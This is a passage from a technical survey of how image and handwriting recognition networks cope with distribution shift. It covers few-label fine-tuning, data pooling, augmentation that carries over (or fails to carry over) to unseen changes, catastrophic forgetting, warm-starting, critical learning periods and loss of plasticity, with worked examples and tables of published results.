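Someone who has transcribed only 16 lines cannot spare any to decide when to stop training. Kohút and Hradiš therefore split the available lines into four parts, trained on three, and noted when the loss on the remaining part was lowest. They did this four times, leaving out a different part each time. One of their better rules takes the latest of the four stopping points and multiplies it by 1.5, because the lowest loss tended to come before the lowest character error rate.

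On average, fine-tuning lowered the character error rate (CER) by 25% with 16 lines and by 50% with 256, so sixteen times as many labels doubled the improvement. For a writer with an initial CER of 8%, reductions of that size would bring it to 6% and 4%. Because the CER cannot fall below zero, fine-tuning recovered at least 25% and 50% of the lost accuracy. The true shares are probably higher, because even a model trained on thousands of lines by the same writer would make some mistakes.

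These two published results, for 16 and 256 lines, are not enough to estimate reliably how many lines a 75% reduction would take, because two different rules fit them exactly. If each doubling of the lines adds the same number of percentage points to the reduction, it would take 4,096 lines. If each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, it would take about 29,000.

With 64 lines, fine-tuning on the unaltered images lowered the CER by 25%, and adding altered copies (data augmentation) lowered it by about a further 10 points. The paper's summary describes its headline figures as results of fine-tuning with augmentation, which would mean that 16 lines with altered copies lowered the CER about as much as 64 without them. Blur, noise, changes of slant and width, and random patches over the letters all helped, but changes of colour had almost no effect. Kohút and Hradiš note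 that an earlier study found the opposite for changes of geometry, so the benefit may depend on how strongly the augmentation distorts the text.

In the 64-line tests, the average character error rate (CER) did not rise for any of the 19 writers. When Kohút and Hradiš fine-tuned copies of the model from earlier stages of its original training, the results were worse and varied more between writers. The original training data thus still contributed to accuracy on the new handwriting, even though the fine-tuning used only the new lines.

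### Preparing a network so that it needs fewer labels

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, varied the number of labels more systematically. They first trained a transformer on images of text lines, using transcriptions as well in only one of their six methods. They then froze the transformer and trained only a small reader on its features, using 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the labelled training lines from six handwriting datasets in five languages.

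MAE (masked autoencoding), in which the network is given an image with parts hidden and learns to fill in the missing pixels, was the most successful of the six ways to prepare the transformer. Its average CER was 8.8% with 10% of the labels and 5.5% with all of them, so ten times as many labels removed 38% of the errors. In Kohút and Hradiš's tests, 16 times as many lines removed a third of the errors left after the first 16 lines, so the gains were similar despite the different designs.

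The preparation method made a bigger difference than the number of labels. With all the labels, the six methods ranged from 5.5 to 19.2%, and none of the methods that do not reconstruct pixels did better than 10.6%. MAE beat those methods with a tenth of the labels. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza attribute this to the fact that most of the variation between pixels in handwriting comes from the strokes, which are what a reader needs, so a network that learns to redraw them learns something useful. Methods that discard fine detail may suit photographs better.

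MAE did better when its unlabelled images came from the same collections as the test lines. When trained on artificial lines in handwriting fonts instead, it reached a CER of 8.4% with all the labels, close to the 8.8% it reached with real pages and a tenth of the labels. The other method that reconstructs pixels also gained from real pages, but the remaining four did worse with them, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. For an archive with thousands of untranscribed pages, training MAE on those pages first may help as much as transcribing ten times as many lines.

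Most of this advantage disappears when labels are plentiful and the whole system can train. After training on 12.5 million artificial lines and then on all the real ones, a system without MAE had a CER of 5.7%, compared with 4.5% for the system with it. Each experiment ran only once. The transformer had already seen lines from all six datasets, so the experiments measure how many labels a network needs to learn these datasets, not how many it needs to recover from a shift.

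### When the old images get in the way

In all the experiments so far, the source data either helped or did little harm. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, propose a general way to check. They divide a dataset into subsets, such as two sources of digits, and split each subset into ten parts. For each part they train three models and test all of them on that part:

- "Same" trains on the other nine parts of the same subset.
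- "Other" trains only on the other subsets.
- "All" trains on both.

If "Same" has enough data, its accuracy can serve as the ceiling. "Other" gives the accuracy before adding target examples, and "All" gives the accuracy after adding them, so the recovered share is

(All − Other) / (Same − Other).

Where "Same" is more accurate than "Other", the share is above 100% if adding the old data to the target data raises accuracy, and below 100% if it lowers accuracy.

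Hocking and colleagues applied this to 20 datasets. In ten of them, pooling never lowered the error on any subset, and in the other ten it never raised it. STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, benefited from pooling, since "All" had a lower error than "Same". For one of its two subsets, "Other" also had a lower error than "Same", so "Same" cannot serve as the ceiling there. MNIST paired with the digits of EMNIST did not benefit. EMNIST's digits fill the frame, whereas MNIST's have a border around them. A model trained on only one of the two sets had an error on the other that was 37 to 39 points higher than "Same".

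KMNIST contains characters from old Japanese books. Its official training and test sets differ so much that a model did better on the test set when trained on about 9,000 images from that set alone than when 54,000 images from the official training set were added.

Hocking and colleagues got these results with a linear model, which they chose partly for its speed. It has one weight per pixel for each class, so the same weights must fit both large and small 7s. A CNN can learn separate features for each size, so fitting one is less likely to reduce its accuracy on the other. The finding that pooling MNIST and EMNIST did not help may therefore not hold for CNNs.

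WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes mixed-training comparisons with deep networks. In one, which used the same tissue image dataset as Miller and colleagues, they added a single slide from the target hospital to the training slides from three other hospitals. Accuracy on the target hospital's other slides rose from about 71% to about 83%, although it varied by several points between training runs. Some of Miller and colleagues' models reached 95% at this hospital without any of its labels, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably at least 95%. If so, adding the slide recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy.

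One slide yields thousands of small labelled images, but they all come from one patient's tissue and share the same stain, so they can contain less new information than you would expect from their number. The same number of labelled images, with a few from each of many slides, would probably have helped more.

On the satellite images, training on a mixture that included the later years raised accuracy in the worst region from about 32% to about 49%. Since so much error remained despite this training, much of it may come from images that are hard to classify in any year.

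Pooling training data from different distributions can either lower or raise the error on the target distribution, depending on how much data is added. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2023), De Silva and colleagues show that as more examples from another distribution are added to a small target dataset, the target error can first fall and then rise above its original level. They prove this for a linear classifier and observe it in deep networks on several image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

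The effect also appears in a much simpler problem. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a quantity with a variance of 1 from 50 target measurements. They add m measurements from another source, whose true average is 0.2 higher, and take the mean of everything. The expected squared error is

1/(50 + m) + (0.2m/(50 + m))².

The first part is chance error, which falls as m grows, and the second is systematic error from the other source, which rises. The squared error is 0.020 without any added measurements, about 0.018 with 20, 0.020 again with 50, and 0.035 with 500. With more target measurements to begin with, there would be less chance error to remove, and the other source would become harmful after fewer added measurements.

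When 100 new images are added to 60,000 old ones, the old data dominate. That does no harm if the two sets agree, but if they conflict, using fewer old images could give a better result than using all of them. De Silva and colleagues found that weighting the two sets suitably can avoid the harm if we know which set each image belongs to. Without this knowledge, none of data augmentation, pretraining or tuning the training settings reliably prevented it. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that the benefit of the weights may also depend on how long the network trains. Recording where each image came from takes little effort, and this information is often impossible to reconstruct later.

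### Why recovery stops short

A network may recover only part of its lost accuracy because it has too few labels, because its training makes poor use of them, or because the new images are harder to classify. These causes can overlap. On the transfer from USPS to MNIST, fine-tuning with one labelled digit per class gave 72.6% accuracy. FADA reached 81.1% with the same labels and 91.5% with seven per class. Harder images can explain few of the remaining errors, since small CNNs trained on all of MNIST classify about 99% of its digits correctly, though at a higher resolution.

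On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, by contrast, neither the number of labels nor the method has an obvious effect on accuracy. Finding out how much of the loss is recoverable would require training a network on tens of thousands of images of the new kind.

| Cause of partial recovery | What to test | Result that points to this cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Double the number of labels several times | Accuracy keeps rising | New writers: 25% fewer character errors with 16 lines, 50% fewer with 256 |
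| Training method | Use the same labels in another way, including without the old images | Accuracy rises with no new labels | USPS → MNIST, one digit per class: 72.6% with fine-tuning, 81.1% with FADA |
| Harder images | Train a comparable network on plentiful target labels | The ceiling itself is well below source accuracy | Probably the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, though its ceiling is unknown |

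## When training on one kind of change helps with another

Users can't always collect examples of the change a network will have to handle. A network trained on photographs taken in fog this winter may have to work in a sandstorm next summer, and data augmentation trains only on changes that someone chose in advance. In published experiments, the effects of training on one change and testing on another have ranged from a large gain in accuracy to a loss.

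### Digits moved up and sideways

Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested this on MNIST with two very similar changes, vertical and horizontal shifts of the digits. They trained a fully connected network on ordinary digits, then trained it again with one kind of shifted digit added, and tested each version on both kinds of shift.

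Adding vertically shifted digits to the ordinary training digits made the network more accurate on vertical shifts but less accurate on horizontal ones. Adding horizontally shifted digits likewise lowered accuracy on vertical shifts. A wider network had the same problem.

A CNN with four convolutional layers did only a little better. Training it on vertical shifts clearly lowered its accuracy on horizontal ones, while training it on horizontal shifts had little effect on its accuracy on vertical ones. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. They also found that adding whitened digits, in which a filter has removed the correlations between pixels, to the training data lowered accuracy on shifted digits.

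A small calculation shows how extra training can do harm. Suppose a classifier adds up two cues, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, and answers by the sign of the total. In the clean data both cues equal the label, which is 1 or −1, and least-squares training that starts from zero gives each cue a weight of ½. If the training data then include random noise of variance v on x₁, the average squared error is

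(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + v w₁²,

which is lowest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The classifier is now immune to noise on x₁ but depends entirely on x₂. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 later affects only x₂, accuracy is 84%, compared with 98% for the classifier that never trained on noise.

Similarly, when the height of a stroke in a digit stops being informative, training may make the network rely more on the stroke's horizontal position, which hasn't changed.

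### Modelling the change as a separate cause

Zhang and colleagues blame the way an ordinary classifier maps pixels straight to labels, and propose a model called deep CAMA that describes how an image comes about. It treats an image x as the effect of the digit y, other causes such as writing style z, and a manipulation m such as a shift:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m).

To classify an image, the program estimates for each of the ten digits how probable the image would be if it showed that digit, given the most plausible style and manipulation. Bayes' rule turns these ten values into probabilities for the digits. Training and adaptation work as follows:

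1. On ordinary digits, the program fixes m at zero, so the model learns digits and styles without any manipulation.
2. If the training data include altered digits, the program infers m for each of them.
3. In use, the program can fine-tune the model on unlabelled altered digits. It changes only the parts of the network that handle m and leaves what the model has learned about digits and styles mostly alone.

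After training only on ordinary digits, the model was slightly more accurate on shifted digits than the fully connected network. Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same shift clearly improved its accuracy, even with only 1% of the shifted test digits. Fine-tuning on the other kind of shift neither helped nor hurt much, so the model still needs examples of a particular shift to improve much on it.

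CAMA's causal structure may not be responsible for its results, because CAMA also has convolutional layers, which the network in the main comparison lacks. Two other models with hidden variables but no such causal structure also came close to CAMA on vertical shifts when none of the models was fine-tuned. The approach is also harder to apply to photographs. Similar models classify fewer than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Zhang and colleagues tested CAMA only on telling airplanes from frogs. It was 88.9% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary CNN with more channels.

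### One distortion at a time

Training on one kind of change fails just as clearly to help with others when the images are photographs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of nine versions of them. One version was in ordinary colour, and each of the others had a single alteration such as blur, rotation, low contrast or noise.

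Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, although people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The training sometimes improved accuracy slightly on other distortions and sometimes reduced it. The most striking case involved uniform noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one had close to chance accuracy on the other.

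A likely reason is that the two kinds of noise need different remedies. A network can reduce uniform noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but this smears black and white specks over their surroundings. Ignoring extreme values can remove the specks, but it leaves the small errors that uniform noise adds to every pixel.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight of the nine versions, leaving out one kind of noise each time. Both networks were highly accurate on all eight but only 11 to 14% accurate on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Training on the other eight versions therefore produced at most about 12% (7.75/63.75, taking guessing as 6.25%) of the improvement over guessing that direct training produced. Some of the loss may come from outdated normalisation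 averages, which the researchers did not re-estimate.

With Jo and Bengio's two filters, training on photographs altered by either one raised the error on photographs altered by the other. However, those networks were trained only on altered photographs, so the comparison is harsher than adding altered copies to ordinary photographs would be.

### Familiar poses, unfamiliar objects

Changes in the position of a real object are harder to imitate with a filter. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, to make pictures from any angle and distance. Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, classified 83% of ordinary views correctly, but its accuracy on the typical object was only 3% over random poses. Rotating an object by about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network classified correctly could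 cause an error.

The researchers then trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified poses of each of the 30 objects. They tested it on random poses of those objects and on seven new objects from the same classes. The table gives the median error.

| Objects in the test | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.7 | 6.7 | 93 |
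| Seven new objects of the same classes | 99.8 | 89.2 | 11 |

The network had learned to recognise a particular school bus from almost any angle, but this barely helped it recognise a different one. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 56.5%, the same as a standard AlexNet's in Recht and colleagues' tests, so training on the new images did not noticeably lower it.

The experiment was poorly suited to teaching the network what unusual poses have in common. Each class had 1,300 poses but only one object, so the network could succeed by memorising that object's paint or texture. Alcorn and colleagues mention this possibility, and add that the network may have used the plain grey background to recognise images from the new set. They expect many more objects would improve the result, but say no suitable public collection existed for testing this.

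### Mixtures that help with changes they leave out

A method called *AugMix* has produced large gains on changes that were absent from training. It applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing, to copies of a photograph, then blends several of these copies with the original. A network therefore hardly ever trains on the same alteration twice. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) report that this sometimes closed more than half of the gap between earlier methods and the best possible performance.

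DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), passes each photograph through a network that normally reproduces images, while randomly disturbing the network's calculations. The resulting images still show the object, but with strange colours, smears and textures.

The next table compares ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The figures for the ordinary network come from tests described in earlier sections. A lower mean corruption error is better.

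| Training | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R, artistic renditions (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A, selected hard photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 63.8 | 2.2 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | – | 62.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 53.2 | 3.9 |

According to Schneider and colleagues' figures, the two methods together recover about half of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C compared with clean photographs, without using copies of the test corruptions.

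Errors on ImageNet-R fell by less, about 17%, but this gain is more surprising because the images show paintings, toys and drawings made by people. Better recognition in general does not explain it. On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, the network with both augmentations had an error rate of 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for the network with ten times as much pretraining data.

The pattern is reversed on ImageNet-A, where pretraining clearly helps and augmentation barely does, so neither method makes a network robust to change in general. Training on altered colours and textures may prepare a network for a painted dog, but it does little for photographs that are hard because of an unusual scene or a misleading background.

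Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, tested new combinations of familiar changes, such as changes in brightness and contrast. They used ten simple operations with 211 settings in total, which gives 211³ (about 9.4 million) ways to apply three in a row. Many of these combinations barely lowered the accuracy of a small CNN trained on MNIST, but a random search through 10,000 of them found one that lowered it from 99.3% to 16%. An evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most damaging candidates, found one that lowered accuracy to 12% in a tenth as many trials.

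Training with operations from the same set raised accuracy in these worst-case tests to between 93 and 98%. The best results came from repeatedly searching for combinations that made the current network fail and adding them to the training. A network evidently does not need training on each of the 9.4 million combinations, but every individual operation in the test was also available in training. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the test used a type of noise that was absent from training.

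### More combinations from the same number of images

More varied training sets are usually also larger, so it is hard to tell whether variety or quantity helps. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* by keeping the number of training images fixed.

The researchers arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset had five car models from five ranges of angles, in realistic computer-generated street scenes. Another had photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and two more had MNIST digits, one with nine positions and the other with nine sizes. The researchers set aside one cell from every row and column for testing, then trained CNNs on images from some of the remaining cells. A network might train on a Ford Thunderbird only from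 the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then be tested on a Thunderbird from the side.

When the same number of training images covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, accuracy rose substantially on unseen combinations but fell somewhat on new images of the trained ones. This measure combined accuracy on category and on viewpoint, which did not always rise together. Still, the result held for several CNN designs and all the datasets, and also when the researchers tested car models from angles at which no car had appeared in training.

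Greater variety in the training views improves accuracy on unseen combinations, even when the added views are no closer to the test views than the existing ones. Madan and colleagues found this by starting with the closest views and adding increasingly distant ones.

They also looked for a mechanism inside the networks. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they measured how strongly it prefers one category (selectivity) and how little its response to that category depends on viewpoint (invariance):

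selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b), invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response),

where a is the unit's average response to its preferred category, b is its average response to the others, and the highest and lowest responses are taken over the views of the preferred category. The score for the unit is the square root of selectivity times invariance.

Suppose a unit's response to a Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 depending on the viewing angle, with an average of 0.9, and its response to other cars averages 0.1. Its selectivity, invariance and score are all 0.8. A unit that responds fully to the front of a Thunderbird and to nothing else has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its score is 0.

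Scores and accuracy on unseen combinations both rose as the number of combinations in training increased. This correlation doesn't prove that such units cause the improvement. Networks that learned category and viewpoint in separate sets of layers also had higher scores, and did much better on unseen combinations than networks that shared layers between the two tasks. On the trained combinations, networks with shared layers did as well or slightly better, so an ordinary test on those combinations would not have shown the advantage of separate layers.

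### One general rule or many special ones

A network can fit altered training images by learning an invariance, which is a rule that ignores the change whatever its exact form, or by learning a separate rule for each form. Both give the same training accuracy, but only the invariance helps with forms that were not in the training images.

The network's design affects which of these it learns. When Madan and colleagues removed the final pooling step from a ResNet-18, its accuracy on digits in unseen positions fell to the baseline, although the training images were the same. Without pooling, the last layer has separate weights for each position, as in Mehlig's digit network. The CNN in the digit-shift experiment, which followed a standard example for CIFAR-10, also lacked this pooling, which may be why convolution helped it so little.

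Variety matters because it makes special rules expensive. Marty and colleagues' account from 2026, in which learning finds the shortest description of the labels, can be extended to this case. Let a special rule cost c bits for each of k changes, and let one general rule cost C bits. If both fit the images equally well, the general rule is shorter once

k > C/c.

If C = 2,000 and c = 200, a learner would need more than ten changes before it switched to a general rule. These numbers are invented, but they show why a network might learn eight special rules from eight versions of a photograph and a general rule from an endless supply of random mixtures.

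The training examples also have to vary in the right way. Alcorn and colleagues varied the pose widely in training but not the object, and then tested the network on a new object.

Training on one change still helps more with another when the two are similar, but how similar they look to a person is a poor guide. The training probably carries over when the same adjustment inside the network handles both changes. By that standard, the two kinds of noise are very different, and a smeared, oddly coloured photograph may be fairly similar to a painting.

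### Training for an unknown shift

In *Deep Learning*, the slides for a talk he gave while at Google, Carlini recommends training on more data and on the distribution shift one cares about. He repeats the second recommendation three times, and adds that such shifts are hard to solve because one has to train on them.

When the shift is known, it is sound to train on it directly. Direct training gave over 70% accuracy on noisy images, while training on eight other versions of the images gave at most 14%. Direct training can also work without labels for the new images, as it does in Pathirage and colleagues' 2026 method for handwriting.

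The advice is of little use when nobody knows what the shift will be. An attacker can choose a change after seeing how the network behaves, and a camera can fail in a way no one thought to simulate. Training on the wrong change may also reduce accuracy on the one that occurs, as it did with the shifted digits.

Generic augmentation only partly solves the problem. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza used it for all their handwriting models in 2025, and the models still did badly on unfamiliar collections. They did not report how much worse the models would have done without it. Training on artificial lines of text in thousands of fonts, which vary the shapes of the letters, helped even when the language did not match that of the target collection.

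Broad training has made the problem smaller since 2018. Li and colleagues introduced six unfamiliar distortions in 2025. Before training on any of them, their web-trained transformer achieved about 63% of the improvement over guessing that direct training gave. For the noise in 2018, that share was at most 12%. This is only a rough sign of progress, because the distortions, networks and amounts of data all differ.

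When the future shift is unknown, developers can still estimate how well a network copes with new kinds of change by leaving one kind out of training, testing on it, and repeating this for each kind. Geirhos and colleagues' networks would have looked robust if they had been tested only on the distortions used in training. A search like Volpi and Murino's can also find weak spots before the network goes into use, but only among the transformations included in the search.

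## Retraining an already trained network: forgetting and reduced ability to learn

A user with new labelled examples can train a fresh network on the old and new images together, fine-tune all the weights of the existing network on the new images alone, or change only some of its layers. The choice affects accuracy on both the new and the old images, but most adaptation experiments do not measure accuracy on the old ones.

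Suppose Mehlig's digit network has trained on 60,000 digits, and 1,000 labelled digits arrive from a new scanner. The table compares the options, assuming 20 passes through the data for those that train on the same images repeatedly.

| Method | Images processed | Labelled images needed | Accuracy on old digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training afresh on everything | 1,220,000 | 61,000 | Mostly safe, because the old digits remain in the loss |
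| Fine-tuning all weights on the new digits | 20,000 | 1,000 | At risk |
| Retraining only the last layer on the new digits | 1,000, to compute their features once, plus a quick fit | 1,000 | At risk, but the old layer is easy to restore |

Training from scratch processes 61 times as many images as fine-tuning. It also requires the old images, which a user may not have if someone else trained the network.

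### Why fine-tuning can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. It follows from the way training changes the weights. Let ∇L(new) be the list of slopes of the new loss, one for each weight, and η the step size. A fine-tuning step changes the weights by −η∇L(new), so the loss on the old images changes by approximately

change in L(old) ≈ −η ∇L(old) · ∇L(new).

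If the two lists of slopes mostly agree, the step also helps with the old images. If they mostly disagree, the step makes the network worse on the old images, and the new loss doesn't counteract this because it is computed without them. At the end of the original training, the slopes of the old loss are close to zero, so the first steps do little damage. The damage grows as the weights move further from their original values.

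Much of this damage may be unnecessary. Take a model with two weights that both start at 0, where

L(old) = 10w₁² + 0.1w₂² and L(new) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Fine-tuning moves both weights equally, to 0.5 and 0.5. The new loss falls to 0, but the old loss rises from 0 to 2.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would also bring the new loss to 0, but would raise the old loss to only 0.1. Fine-tuning does not reach them because it minimizes only the new loss, which is 0 for both solutions.

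### Replay and penalties on weight change

Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. The training loss then includes part of the old loss, so training can find weights that suit both the old and new data. Replay requires some storage and computing, and the stored examples must represent the old data well.

A penalty on weight change needs no old images during the update. The program minimises

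L(new) + (λ/2) Σ F(i) (w(i) − w(i, old))²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and F(i) measures how much weight i matters to the old task. With equal values of F, the two-weight model would still end near 0.5 and 0.5 under a weak penalty. With values proportional to 10 and 0.1, it would end near 0.01 and 0.99. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, takes F from the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to each weight. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, note that weights with low Fisher information can change with little effect on the network's performance.

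In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) taught small fully connected networks the MNIST digits one at a time, from 0 to 9, and measured forgetting by tracking accuracy on the digit 3. They repeated the test with a faint four-pixel square in the corner of 90% of the training 3s, but none of the test 3s. The table gives accuracy in percent for a replay method and for OWM, which restricts weight changes to directions that hardly affect the network's outputs for earlier inputs.

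| Training 3s | Method | Just after learning 3 | After learning all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Replay | 99.3 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary | OWM | 99.5 | 89.3 |
| 90% with a faint square | Replay | 97.8 | 72.2 |
| 90% with a faint square | OWM | 92.9 | 51.9 |

With replay, the error on ordinary 3s rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. Choosing among ten digits instead of four accounts for some of the increase, but probably not much, since fully connected networks trained on all ten digits together reach about 98% accuracy. With the replay and restriction methods tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the second class fell from at least 94% to between 53% and 85%.

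Learning one class at a time is an especially harsh test of forgetting. A network that trains only on 4s can reach zero loss by labeling every image "4", so without protection it could completely lose its ability to recognize the other digits. Digits from a new scanner would normally include all ten classes, so fine-tuning on them should cause less forgetting.

The faint square shows how a shift can make forgetting worse. Guo and colleagues found that the square did little harm when a network learned all the digits together. In sequential training, the methods seem to have protected mainly the ability to recognise 3s with the square. Most of the damage appeared only after the network had learned more digits, so a test right after an update can miss it.

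### Starting from old weights

Earlier training can also limit how well a network learns later, even when forgetting doesn't matter. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it fitted them, then continued on the full set. They compared it with one trained on the full set from random weights. Both halves came from the same distribution, so there was no shift.

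| Dataset and training algorithm | Random start (%) | Start from old weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| House numbers, plain gradient descent | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| House numbers, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. In one illustration of the effect, each stage lasted 350 passes through the data. Both networks fitted their training images perfectly, so the lower accuracy appeared only on new images. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to reduce this accuracy somewhat.

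The accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 because Ash and Adams used no data augmentation and a small, fixed learning rate (the step size). Other settings removed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting fresh, so the old weights saved no computing, and the final weights bore little relation to them.

Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes each weight before the new training begins:

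w ← λw + a small random number, with λ between 0 and 1.

Shrinking lowers the network's confidence without changing its answers much. In a network of four layers with no thresholds or normalisation, λ = 0.6 multiplies every score by 0.6⁴, or 0.13. Scores of 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for the other eight digits become 0.78, 0.52 and 0. The top answer is still "7", but its probability falls from 87% to 18%. Images that the network already classified correctly therefore influence training again, so the new images no longer dominate it. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch in much less time.

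Despite these results, fine-tuning on a few labels can still help. When Ash and Adams moved networks from one dataset to another, starting from the old weights often helped if the second dataset was small. There was often a dataset size above which training from scratch did better, but they could not predict that size. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of these two approaches.

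### Blurred images early in training

Achille and colleagues tested whether a network can recover from early training on poor images. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They trained a CNN on the blurred images for a varying number of passes, then on sharp images for 160 more.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times the error of a network trained only on sharp images. Forty passes of blur did the most harm when they began around pass 30, and little or none when they began late in training. The researchers call the sensitive phase a critical period, after similar effects of poor early vision in animals.

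The CNN's learning rate fell by 3% with each pass, so after 100 passes over blurred images it was 5% of its initial value. This decay alone could make recovery harder, but a critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, and in a fully connected network on MNIST.

The effect depends on what the early images lack. Training first on upside-down images or with permuted labels caused no lasting loss, and training first on pure noise did less harm than training on blurred images. Measurements of Fisher information suggest that blur leaves the middle layers underdeveloped because the network learns to rely on coarse features in its later layers. A network first trained on low-resolution scans may therefore have trouble using sharper ones. The experiment gives no similar reason to expect trouble when moving from sharp images to blurred ones.

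### Hundreds or thousands of updates

The largest losses occur over much longer sequences. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a CNN with three convolutional layers learned to distinguish two ImageNet classes, then two others, and so on for 2,000 tasks. For each task, it made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images, which adds up to about six million weight updates over all the tasks. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

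Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn new tasks. Each test covers only the task just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks does not affect the result. Many units in the affected networks become dormant. A rectified linear unit that outputs zero for every image has a slope of zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it.

The researchers also trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time while keeping the old ones. Each stage lasted 200 passes through the training data, for a total of 4,000. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, and it fell behind only after 40 classes, or about 1,600 passes. By the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

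Penalising large weights preserved plasticity in the ImageNet test for at least 5,000 tasks, and shrink and perturb also worked well there. On CIFAR-100, however, the network that lost plasticity already had such a penalty, and shrink and perturb only reduced the loss. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' own method, removed it. The method works as follows:

1. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A low value means that the unit contributes little to the next layer.
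2. At long intervals, the program selects the unit with the lowest value, leaving out recently replaced ones. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 network, this happened about once every 200 updates.
3. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately change the network's answers.

Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Their CIFAR-100 result is more reassuring about a single update than Ash and Adams's result, because the first additions did not harm later learning. One likely reason is that they reset the learning rate to a high value at every stage and used data augmentation. For someone who updates a digit reader once with a few hundred labels, forgetting is probably a bigger risk than lost plasticity. The long experiments more closely resemble a system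 that retrains every day for years.

Researchers are still studying what reduces a network's ability to learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites explanations based on dormant units and on the curvature of the loss, among others.

### Freezing the early layers

A common rule is to freeze the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, and retrain the later ones. In *Neural Dataset Generality*, Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016) tested this rule on characters with a CNN of three convolutional layers. In one experiment, they trained the network on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 8, then on a few examples of the other seven digits. The table gives accuracy on those seven.

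| Examples per digit | Random start (%) | Old weights, only the last layer retrained (%) | Old weights, all layers retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| 50 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 97.4 |

Starting from old weights added 6 to 22 points, and retraining all the layers instead of only the last added another 1 to 4. The network with a random start did worse with ten examples per digit than with five, so chance can shift results by at least a couple of points. Retraining every layer still did best at all seven sample sizes tested. Venkatesan and colleagues chose the digits 4, 5 and 8 by trial and error as the ones that helped most with the others, so the gains may be larger than usual.

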